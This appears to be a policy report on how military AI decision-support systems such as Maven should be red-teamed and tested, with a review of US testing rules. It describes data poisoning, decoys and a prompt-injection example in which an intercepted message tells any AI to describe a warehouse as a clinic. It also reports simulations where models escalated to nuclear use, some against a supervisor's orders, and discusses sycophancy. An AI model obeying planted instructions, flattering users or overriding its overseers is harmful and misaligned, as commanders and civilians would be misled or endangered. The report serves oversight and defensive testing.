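Suppose an intelligence staff wants to know whether an enemy keeps missiles in a warehouse beside a river port. An AI decision-support system that helps with this has six parts, two of which are people:

- Data feeds bring in satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted messages and lists of known sites.
- Models turn the data into findings. One may pick out vehicles in an image, while a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reads reports and writes answers.
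- Retrieved documents are the reports that the software looks up and gives to the language model along with the question.
- The interface shows the result, perhaps as a map with a ranked list of targets beside it.
- The operator, usually an analyst, asks the questions, checks the answers and passes on a recommendation.
- The approving commander decides whether to strike.

An error can enter at any of these points and carry through to later steps. The commander may see the warehouse only as a list entry with a confidence level, without most of the evidence behind it.

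The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, which grew out of a 2017 project to help analysts search drone footage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes the present version as a layer over sensor data, satellite images and information about troops. It matches a threat with the weapons available and gives a commander options, and users can question it in ordinary language. Military officials have said that it draws on more than 150 data sources (cited in Manson, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, 2026). *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) says that an Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

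### Maven in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. In the first week, Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesperson for US Central Command, told Manson that AI tools screened incoming data and generated "points of interest" for analysts. Hawkins declined to name the tools and said they did not make targeting decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the command, wrote on March 11 that humans would always decide what to shoot and when.

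Officials later named Maven. *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) reported that in June Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, swore in a court statement that Maven had enabled US forces to attack 2,000 targets within 96 hours. At a conference in September, Stanley said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Another official there said that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

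Much of what the public knows about how the system worked comes from anonymous sources. People familiar with the operations told Manson that Anthropic's Claude was among the language models installed in Maven and had become central to the campaign. According to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), two people told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude had proposed hundreds of targets during the planning, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance. These accounts are plausible and broadly agree, but they are weaker evidence than a sworn statement.

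Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude and Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US forces did hit about that many, but the number of targets struck does not establish how many AI proposed.

It is also unclear which language model did what. Stanley credited Grok Gov, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, while Manson's sources credited Claude. Both could be right, since Maven can run several models. But Stanley was arguing against a lawsuit that could have shut down the turbines powering an xAI data center, so had reason to stress Grok's importance. A red team would have to find out which model did what before it started testing, because a test of one model reveals little about another.

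None of these figures measures how often the system was right. The department and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analyzed early American use of AI for targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the AI was introduced, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the AI caused the increase.

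A more accurate system would still leave open the biggest question, which is whether speed and scale lead to victory. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former State Department official Steven Feldstein said that the military used these systems mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. That is a false assumption in a plan, which a command red team should examine.

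### Failures that an attacker causes

An ordinary network break-in can do harm at nearly every part of the system. An intruder with an analyst's password could read the staff's questions and learn which sites interest the commander. One who can edit the list of known sites could move the warehouse's recorded location 300 meters, onto an apartment block. One who only wants to cause disruption could take the system offline. An outage would do more harm than it once did, because Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). That leaves the staff with fewer tools to use during an outage and fewer independent ones to check Maven against.

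A dispute with a supplier can also threaten a system's availability. Hours before the bombing began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to remove it. The military kept using Claude. One person told the Post that the department depended heavily on the platform and might use government powers to keep it if Anthropic cut off access.

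Data poisoning corrupts a model before the military gets it. An adversary slips altered examples into the data developers use for training, and the model learns a small, specific error, such as mistaking a missile launcher under a certain kind of netting for a fuel truck. It would otherwise behave normally. A red team with three weeks can't retrain a commercial model or inspect everything that went into it, but it could try to tamper with the data the department uses to train or adjust its own models.

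An adversary can also falsify what the sensors record without touching the software. It might transmit false position signals, or park wooden launchers outside an empty warehouse. Armies have long used decoys, and human analysts fall for them too. But an adversary that finds a decoy the model mistakes for a launcher can probably reuse it wherever the same model is in service, while a second human analyst might well recognize it as a fake.

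Instructions planted in documents, usually called prompt injection, are a newer problem. A language model receives the user's question and the retrieved reports as one stretch of text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish the user's request from a command in a report. The enemy could exploit this without breaking into anything, by sending a message that it expects the Americans to intercept and including an instruction for any AI to describe the warehouse as a clinic. The trick may well fail, since developers train models to resist it. An analyst who read the original message would spot it at once, but the staff bought the system so that analysts wouldn't have to read every message.

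### Failures that need no attacker

Outdated data can do as much damage as false data. Early in the war, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, southern Iran, and killed more than 160 people. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian news summary, reports that a preliminary department inquiry found that an American Tomahawk had probably hit the school. People familiar with the findings said the strike relied on old coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite images show that the school had been separate from a neighboring military site since about 2017.

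Nothing in that account shows that AI played a part in the strike, and Manson found no indication that it did. But a decision-support system could easily pass on the same kind of error. A model that ranks known sites by importance may never compare an entry with a recent photograph unless someone designed it to.

Models also do badly when conditions differ from those in their training data. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learns to find flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston but might not find them in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. A model that learned what warehouses look like in one region has the same weakness in a war fought elsewhere. Testing may also miss some faults that appear only once the system is in use.

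Language models sometimes present invented facts as certain. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark in which leading models did this on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions, and on up to 94% of questions about things that don't exist. Those rates are a poor guide to Maven today, because the models tested are well over a year old and a system that looks up documents before answering has less need to guess. Such errors still matter because an invented grid reference looks exactly like a real one. An operator can catch the error by opening the cited report, if the interface links to it and there is time to read it.

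A model may also give users the answer they want, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. If an analyst asks the system to confirm that the dock workers have gone home, it may be more likely to say yes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, worry that a system could give a low estimate of civilian casualties because an accurate one would complicate the mission. Testers can check for sycophancy fairly easily by asking the same question twice, once as someone who hopes the port is empty and once as someone who hopes it isn't, and comparing the answers.

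### Escalation in simulated crises

Advice to escalate is harder to call an error, because escalation is occasionally the right choice and there is no known correct answer to check against. Researchers instead observe what models do in simulated crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which five models chose among 27 actions over a simulated 14-day crisis. All five were prone to sudden escalation. A 2025 follow-up with 12 newer models found cases of nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

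Payne (2026) ran a longer and more realistic game in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

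Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because a rule meant to imitate accidents occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 seemed much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons when it faced a deadline. It used them in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. That is worrying in a tool for people who work under time pressure. However, the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from the rest of the scenario. The game also had no human players for comparison, and the models played leaders rather than advisers.

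Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came closer to testing advice. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises, and asked eight models to recommend a course of action from a fixed list. They varied the country receiving the advice and put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

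In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended a strike less than 2% of the time. The average rate was 31% when the models advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, since countries have different nuclear policies and some of the differences in the rates may be appropriate. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the idea of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate for three of the eight models, by four to eight percentage points.

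For a commander, the most important result may be how often the models gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. A staff that asked only once would not know that the model could have answered differently.

The two studies seem to disagree about nuclear use, which was rare in one and common in the other. Repetition explains part of the gap, because Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98^16). That is still far below 64%, so the rest of the gap presumably comes from the game itself, in which each side responds to the other's escalation and could lose its country.

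Both experiments used models that their makers have since replaced. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* also has no human baseline, and it offers only fixed options, though a real adviser might suggest a private message or ask for more information. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) used newer models in a simulated dispute over Greenland. Every model moved toward escalation, though Claude Opus 4.7 barely did. In one run, Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, reached the highest escalation score with few detected lies and justified its moves in calm legal and institutional language. A staff officer watching for wild or dishonest advice could miss that kind of escalation.

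None of these researchers tested Maven, whose configuration and instructions could make its models behave quite differently. The experiments are a good reason to test the system that commanders use, but they don't show what it would recommend.

### Whether soldiers trust AI too much

Bad advice does harm only if someone acts on it, so much depends on the operator and the commander. The two best recent experiments with military subjects found less automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, than many people had feared.

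In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 young people with some university education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, which might be wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to know the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the other group in 9%.

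Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated from their statistical model that cadets had about an 8% chance of following it, compared with 18% for the public. The cadets still did much better, perhaps because of their training, but the experiment could not establish why.

Kahn and colleagues also found that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concluded that distrust of AI was the more common problem. That figure is probably too high. They say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 516 cadet trials roughly match the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). The count therefore seems to include many cadets who had the right answer from the start and kept it.

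The second experiment was more realistic. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of an AI system used in military targeting on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), there was strong evidence of aversion to the AI, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the AI's reasoning reduced the aversion. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), describing what appears to be the same work, reports that participants approved strikes more readily if human intelligence officers, rather than the AI, had supplied the information, and that more detailed information closed the gap. The researchers saw no automation bias but stressed that this was one study with clear limits.

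Distrust of a decision-support system can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it. Giving users more explanation is only a partial solution, because it may make them more willing to accept bad recommendations as well as good ones, particularly if a language model can write a fluent justification for either.

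Automation bias may still be a serious problem for Maven. About half the AI's advice in the West Point experiment was wrong, which gave participants good reason to be careful. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with automation that was consistently accurate. An analyst who has checked 200 recommendations and found nothing wrong will probably check the next one less thoroughly. The experiments also put people under far less pressure than a war would. If 20 people working 12-hour shifts had to review 1,000 targets in a day, they could spend about 14 minutes of one person's time on each. Central Command surely had more people and had prepared many of its targets in advance, but the number of targets can grow much faster than the number of reviewers.

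Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that their adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. This is sensible if the testing was good, but a clean report from a red team could make operators less careful about failures that the red team never looked for.

### A warning and a more measured account

In their memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the human at the end of the process offers less protection than people assume, because the system has already selected the options that person sees. They also expect the room for human oversight to shrink as the systems become more capable. Their remedies include a named person accountable for each engagement, careful human review of every AI-generated target and a readable record of the system's reasoning.

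Commanders must absorb a lot of information quickly, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University says AI can help if they know its limits. CSET asks whether a system has a clearly defined purpose, whether its data supports its conclusions, and how well the human and the machine work as a team. It recommends that commanders set the time and place for using a system, that operators pass examinations before using one in lethal operations, and that units recertify regularly and keep records of mistakes.

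Probasco and colleagues argue that no amount of data will make an enemy's next move as predictable as tomorrow's weather, because it doesn't follow physical laws and has no long record of measurements behind it. A system that predicts it confidently therefore deserves extra suspicion. They also prefer narrow tools to an all-purpose assistant, because testers can check a narrow tool against its intended job.

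The two accounts list many of the same faults and differ mainly over how much a trained human can catch. The West Point results give some support to CSET's confidence in training. The memo has less direct evidence, since it takes its technical failures from experiments and claims only that they could plausibly occur in military operations. But Maven has moved away from the conditions that CSET recommends. It has 100,000 users and a growing list of tasks, so its purpose isn't narrow, and few of its users can have had the preparation that West Point cadets get. This makes the institute's warning more persuasive for Maven than it would be for a small tool with expert operators.

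### What the Instruction covers

The Instruction does not mention AI, so any account of how it applies to these failures is an interpretation. Three passages matter most. First, red teams may test for vulnerabilities that "internal or external actors may exploit" to affect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the Department of Defense's information or systems, which means an attacker might read information, alter it or make it unavailable. Second, red-team operations extend to "specialized technologies". The Instruction lists radio and weapons systems only as examples, so AI could reasonably be another. Third, a red team's findings should show how an adversary could deny, degrade, disrupt or destroy the department's ability to fight.

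| Failure | Where it enters | Fit with the Instruction | Would a cyber red team catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network compromise | Any part with an account or a connection | Good | Probably, since this is its usual work |
| Poisoned training data | Model | Good, as an attack on integrity | Seldom, because the supplier holds the data |
| Deceptive sensor inputs | Data feeds | Good for false signals, weaker for physical decoys | Sometimes, if the team can reach the sensors |
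| Instructions planted in documents | Retrieved documents | Good | Yes, if the team thinks to try it |
| Invented facts | Model | Poor | Only by chance |
| Telling users what they want to hear | Model, in response to the operator | Poor | Only by chance |
| Escalatory advice | Model | Poor | Very unlikely |
| Automation bias | Operator and commander | Partial | Partly, if staff accept a target that the team has planted |

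It is hard to say whether a decoy counts as a cyberattack. If the enemy parks a wooden launcher outside the warehouse, the satellite accurately records a real object, and nobody has altered the department's information. A false radio signal is much closer to a cyberattack, and the department expressly includes radio.

The Instruction can reasonably be read more broadly. When a red team tests a new system, it may exploit "identified vulnerabilities and other weaknesses", and "other weaknesses" must cover something beyond vulnerabilities. Red teams already exploit human weaknesses, for example by tricking a supervisor into revealing a password, and an analyst's habit can harm the commander's mission in the same way as a weak router. If a staff approves almost any target with a confidence level above 90%, an enemy only has to get a false target above that level, and a red team could show how.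 An enemy might also run a similar model of its own to find questions that the American system is likely to get wrong.

But even on this reading, a weakness counts only if somebody exploits it. A system might misidentify one building in 200, with no pattern that an enemy could use. Over 13,000 targets, that would be 65 mistakes, and a red team imitating an intruder might never see one. To find that error rate, testers need a statistical test rather than an attack, using a large sample of buildings whose true use they already know. Judging whether a system's advice is too escalatory takes knowledge of strategy, and the National Security Agency doesn't certify red teams for that.

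The Instruction is probably best read as covering any failure an adversary could cause or use, including some in the model and the people around it, but not errors that arise by themselves. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, doesn't cover those errors either, because according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways it leaves out decision-support systems altogether. A red team may also lack the skills to find the failures that the Instruction does cover. For example, a team that has spent years stealing passwords could get into the warehouse database on the first day but never think of hiding a sentence in an intercepted message.

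## Who must test military AI before it is used

An AI decision-support system can fail in many ways that the Instruction doesn't cover, so other rules have to require testing for those failures. The Department of Defense has strict rules for AI in weapons and fairly demanding ones for older kinds of AI in other systems. The rules for other systems exclude large language models, which the department wants to deploy within 30 days of their release. Congress has ordered an assessment of every major AI system, but the department has until January 2028 to finish it.

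Suppose the intelligence staff studying the warehouse by the river port uses one model to find vehicles in satellite images and a language model to read reports. The language model's developer releases a better version, and the staff wants to use it immediately. Whether anyone must test the new version by attacking it before the staff uses it depends on how the department classifies the system, what kind of model it is and how many people use it.

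### When advice counts as part of a weapon

The strictest testing rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected.

The service or agency that develops such a weapon must test it under realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", who change their methods to defeat it. According to the department, causes of failure include decoys, false signals, human error and poor interaction between people and machines, so the tests should cover much more than break-ins. The directive doesn't require a certified red team to carry out this adversarial testing.

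The directive requires three senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service, with exceptions such as some defensive systems. It sets no calendar deadlines. At the second review, the officials check that testing has covered what an adversary might do. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the testing rules.

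The directive does not cover systems that "are not weapon systems". However, its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes pointing out potential targets to an operator and ranking those already selected, which describes much of what Maven does. The directive therefore applies to such software when it is built into a missile launcher, but probably not when it runs on an analyst's computer, even though the analyst's list may lead to the same strike. Rosen and Anderson-Samways' view that the directive leaves out decision-support systems seems right for a separate platform such as Maven, but too broad for software inside a weapon.

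The line may become harder to draw. In April 2026, the department revised its doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg reported in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* that the doctrine's drafters envision systems in which AI initiates actions while a human monitors them. They write that in current systems a human initiates the actions. An official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If AI began attacks under human supervision, the system would presumably count as an autonomous weapon under the directive, because that category includes weapons that an operator can override.

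President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the department does not seem to have published one yet. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

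### The AI test manual and its exception

Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), fits the staff's system better. The operational test office wrote it, and it took effect on December 9, 2024. It applies to all kinds of AI-enabled systems, including software that only gives advice.

The program manager must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. The service's operational test agency must keep a set of test data hidden from the developers, and an independent set must include examples unlike those in training. For the image model, these could be photographs of ports in a region the developers never used. Testers must also find out whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it behaves unexpectedly, which is relevant to automation bias.

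When testers examine whether an AI-enabled system can survive attack, the manual requires adversarial tests that include poisoned data, inputs designed to deceive the model and attempts to extract information from it. The manual sets no fixed dates, so the timing depends on the program's milestones. Testing must continue after the system enters service because an update or a change in the incoming data could alter how well the model works.

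But the manual, as issued, does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The test office planned to add them once test methods matured. In the example, testers would have to attack the image model but not the language model beside it. The drafters clearly knew about the problem, because they list hallucinations among the things test plans must account for.

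There was a reasonable case for the exception in 2024, because testers can compare an image model's answer with a photograph of a known building but have no agreed way to score a two-page assessment of an enemy's intentions. But the exception now leaves out the models the department is spreading fastest. In December 2025, the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to offer generative AI to its three million personnel.

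Two other documents cover testing during development. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) is a guidebook, so program offices can depart from it. It recommends testing how people and machines work together and whether users trust a system to the right degree. Jamison (2026) reported in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* that a newer manual, 5000.103, sets procedures for cyber testing of all the department's systems during development. The staff's system would therefore need cyber testing whatever kind of AI it contained, but that testing could still miss instructions planted in documents.

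### The Chief Information Officer's security guidance

The Chief Information Officer's requirements for securing AI are in the AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since September 8, 2026, that bars the department's components from using AI tools to develop proprietary software unless the tools meet the guide's requirements and have formal cybersecurity approval.

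Developers must treat code written by AI as unverified and give it the same kind of review and security testing as code written by people. A human must approve any change that AI makes to functions critical for security or safety. Teams must also record the models and versions they used, which would help a red team trace a flaw to its source.

MeriTalk mentions no requirement for red teaming, and the instruction covers the use of AI to write programs. If a developer used AI to build the map on the analyst's screen, someone would have to check the map's code, but the instruction would not require anyone to check whether the language model gives a commander good advice.

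### What Congress ordered

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a team to assess AI models, headed by the department's chief digital and AI officer. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a policy on AI security.

| Due date | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Secretary of Defense | Set up the assessment team |
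| June 16, 2026 | Secretary of Defense | Adopt a department-wide policy on AI security |
| August 31, 2026 | Secretary of Defense | Report to Congress on how well current AI security works |
| January 1, 2027 | Secretary of Defense | Name organizations to lead on each area of AI use |
| June 1, 2027 | Assessment team | Finish a standard framework for assessing models |
| January 1, 2028 | Secretary of Defense | Finish assessing all major AI systems |

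Neither the security policy nor the report on AI security seems to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the department met those deadlines.

Neither section uses the term "red teaming". The security policy must address planted instructions, model tampering and "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and it must set standards for testing. A policy that did this well would almost have to include adversarial testing, but the department could try to comply with a checklist. The assessment framework must contain testing procedures, but Congress left their content to the team.

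An AI system is "major" if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or other department functions, and is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Maven easily has enough users. A targeting tool with 40 users in a special operations unit would not count, even if commanders acted on every target it suggested. Congress also did not bar the department from using a system before assessing it.

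Other provisions of the act affect testing less directly. According to the legal publication Lawfare, intelligence agencies must develop testing standards for common uses of AI, with the level of testing matched to the risk. This could help a targeting staff that depends on those agencies' data. The act also bans the department from using AI from certain Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the Secretary may grant waivers for research, training and evaluation. A red team would presumably need a waiver to imitate an opponent that uses DeepSeek's models.

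In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would require the companies to report more. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the bill would apply mainly to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model. They would also have to disclose cases in which a model had evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting.

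This would give testers useful leads, but the bill as Vincent describes it would not require the department to attack a model before using it. There is no public sign that the bill has advanced since October. Congress can change the dates in the table through the fiscal 2027 authorization act, so a program office should check them against that act before relying on them.

### The 30-day aim and the power to waive rules

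On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy, issued by the Department of War (2026), aimed at faster AI deployment. The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery. The department also aims to deploy new frontier models, the most capable available, within 30 days of their release, which Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* calls the "AI Model Parity" requirement.

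The board can waive only some testing rules, so it matters where each rule comes from. The last column of this table is an inference from the limits of the board's power, and a rule the board could waive may still be in full force.

| Rule | Does it reach a system that only advises? | Adversarial testing | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon | Required | Apparently |
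| Manual 5000.101 | Yes, but not generative AI | Required | Apparently, except where a law demands the test |
| Chief Information Officer's September 2026 instruction | Only when developers use AI to write its software | Security testing of code | Apparently |
| Section 1512 on AI security | Yes | Implied by the threats it lists | No |
| Section 1533 on assessment | Yes, if the system is major | Left to the assessment team | No |

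The rules that the board cannot waive are also the least specific about adversarial testing, and they allow assessment to come long after a model is in use. If a company released a model on January 4, 2027, the department would aim to have it in use by February 3. The framework for assessing it would not be due for another four months, and the assessment could come as late as January 2028. By then, the department might have replaced the model several times if it kept to its aim.

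Thirty days is enough for some testing, since most of the weapon tests in GAO's 2018 review took no more than a few weeks. But a program office also has to find testers, get permission and prepare realistic data, and it could not do all that from scratch for every new model.

President Trump reinforced the push on June 5, 2026, with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists the memorandum's four pillars as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under "adoption", agencies are to deploy AI faster and get better access to frontier models. Under "assurance", they must ensure that systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and protect them from unauthorized interference.

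Kane and Chaudhry object that the President gave agencies a month to deploy new models but did not name an office to provide the assurance or direct money to it. They are largely right, but the President did assign some of the work. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, the Committee on National Security Systems and the director of the Office of Management and Budget must issue policy on governing AI in national security systems. It is less clear who will do the testing than who will write the rules.

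### A common system for testing models

The department has looked for a way to test models quickly. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies to propose a standard evaluation system. It worked with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on the project, known as Mystic Depot.

The main part would be a "harness", software that can connect to any company's model and run the same tests on it. The defense journalist Michael Peck reports that it had to support automated red teaming, including hostile prompts and known patterns of attack. It also had to simulate failing networks and compare how well people, AI, and people working with AI performed the same mission. Those comparisons could help with the warehouse, because a language model might do well alone and still make an analyst's judgment worse.

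The Defense Innovation Unit also wanted ways to create benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top secret work, according to Executive Gov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. The benchmarks had to be hard to game, since a company might otherwise train its model to pass the test without making the model more useful. Companies had until March 24 to respond. The unit does not seem to have announced a winner or a working system, and its request did not require any program office to use the harness.

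Even a good harness would run mostly pre-programmed attacks. It could test a new model against 5,000 known attacks within hours, which would make the 30-day aim much more realistic. It would be less likely to reveal whether the model is vulnerable to new attacks that an enemy might develop.

### The argument over speed

Hegseth argues that slow approval is itself dangerous. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that barriers, including testing and evaluation, are "now treated as operational risks". Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, has said that "speed defines victory in the AI era". A staff that waits a year for a better model has to use a worse one in the meantime, and an enemy may not face the same delay.

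Some evidence supports this view. For example, the weapon program that could need months to test a security update was leaving a known weakness open in the meantime. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the present policy but agree that removing many of the barriers was long overdue. Officials can also point to Maven's heavy use in the Iran campaign as a sign that commanders want these tools.

Officials also want the department to learn faster by using AI. This makes sense up to a point, because users will try things that no tester thought of. But the department can learn from a fault only if somebody notices it. If US forces bomb the warehouse, the staff may not learn for weeks whether there were missiles inside, and may never learn which part of the system was wrong.

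A GAO report of October 14, 2026, suggests that the department is not always set up to monitor AI after deployment. GAO surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and supporting tactical decisions. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage and may still get monitoring plans. A 2021 department memo on responsible AI encourages monitoring but isn't binding.

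Critics mainly complain that the department is adding models faster than it adds people and equipment to test them. Kane and Chaudhry point out that in May 2026 it went from one to eight approved frontier AI suppliers on its most highly classified networks, without a matching increase in testing capacity. The number of models to test probably grew less, since some of the eight suppliers, such as Oracle, mainly provide cloud services.

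The staffing figures are stronger evidence. The office responsible for the department's responsible-AI program had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the program's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April and that its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The office belongs to the chief digital and AI officer, who must also lead the assessment team that Congress ordered. The operational test office has also lost staff.

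Kane and Chaudhry also note that the department missed its own July 2026 deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. They take this as a sign that removing barriers was not enough. The missed deadline is weak evidence about testing, because projects can be late for many reasons, including a decision to test them longer.

In fiscal 2024, DOT&E judged six of 28 test efforts inadequate, or 21%, compared with 10% over the previous eight years, partly because programs put systems into service early with too little operational testing. These figures cover military systems in general rather than AI, and they predate the current strategy. If the true rate were still 10%, a result at least this bad would occur by chance in about one year in 20. The share of tests that the office judged fully adequate hardly changed, at 64% compared with 66%, so the decline in adequacy may be smaller than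 it looks.

The same report contains a better argument for testing before use. DOT&E had enough data to judge how well 13 systems performed their missions and found only seven fully effective, though program offices had presumably expected all 13 to work.

Some critics argue that testing speeds up adoption because soldiers avoid tools they don't trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* gives the example of a research program on AI for air combat, in which test pilots often took over from the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. The example supports giving users early practice with a system, but it doesn't establish how much testing they need before they will trust it.

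Stassis (2026) reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that Michael has also argued that AI companies are responsible for being careful about how people could turn their models into weapons. Company tests can spare the department some work, but the Federation's memo sensibly points out that outside vendors can't fully reproduce the military's missions or its classified knowledge of threats, and recommends that the department do its own red teaming before deployment.

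Officials and critics disagree more about using a language model to rank targets than about using the same model to summarize shipping schedules. It is reasonable to improve the summaries through use, because an error might waste only an hour of an analyst's time, while an error in ranking targets can kill people before anyone can learn from it. Congress told the assessment team to match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, which would allow quick approval for summarizing schedules and require serious red teaming for ranking targets. Until the team finishes its framework, the authorizing official who allows a new language model onto the staff's network has no public department-wide standard for judging the model's advice.

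## What AI red-teaming exercises have found

Few military tests of AI under attack have produced public results. In the best-documented one, volunteers reported more than 800 possible problems with medical chatbots, but the Department of Defense published little beyond that total. A newer research program plans to attack the AI in ground vehicles and drones but does not seem to have released any results yet. Outsiders had been urging this kind of work for years.

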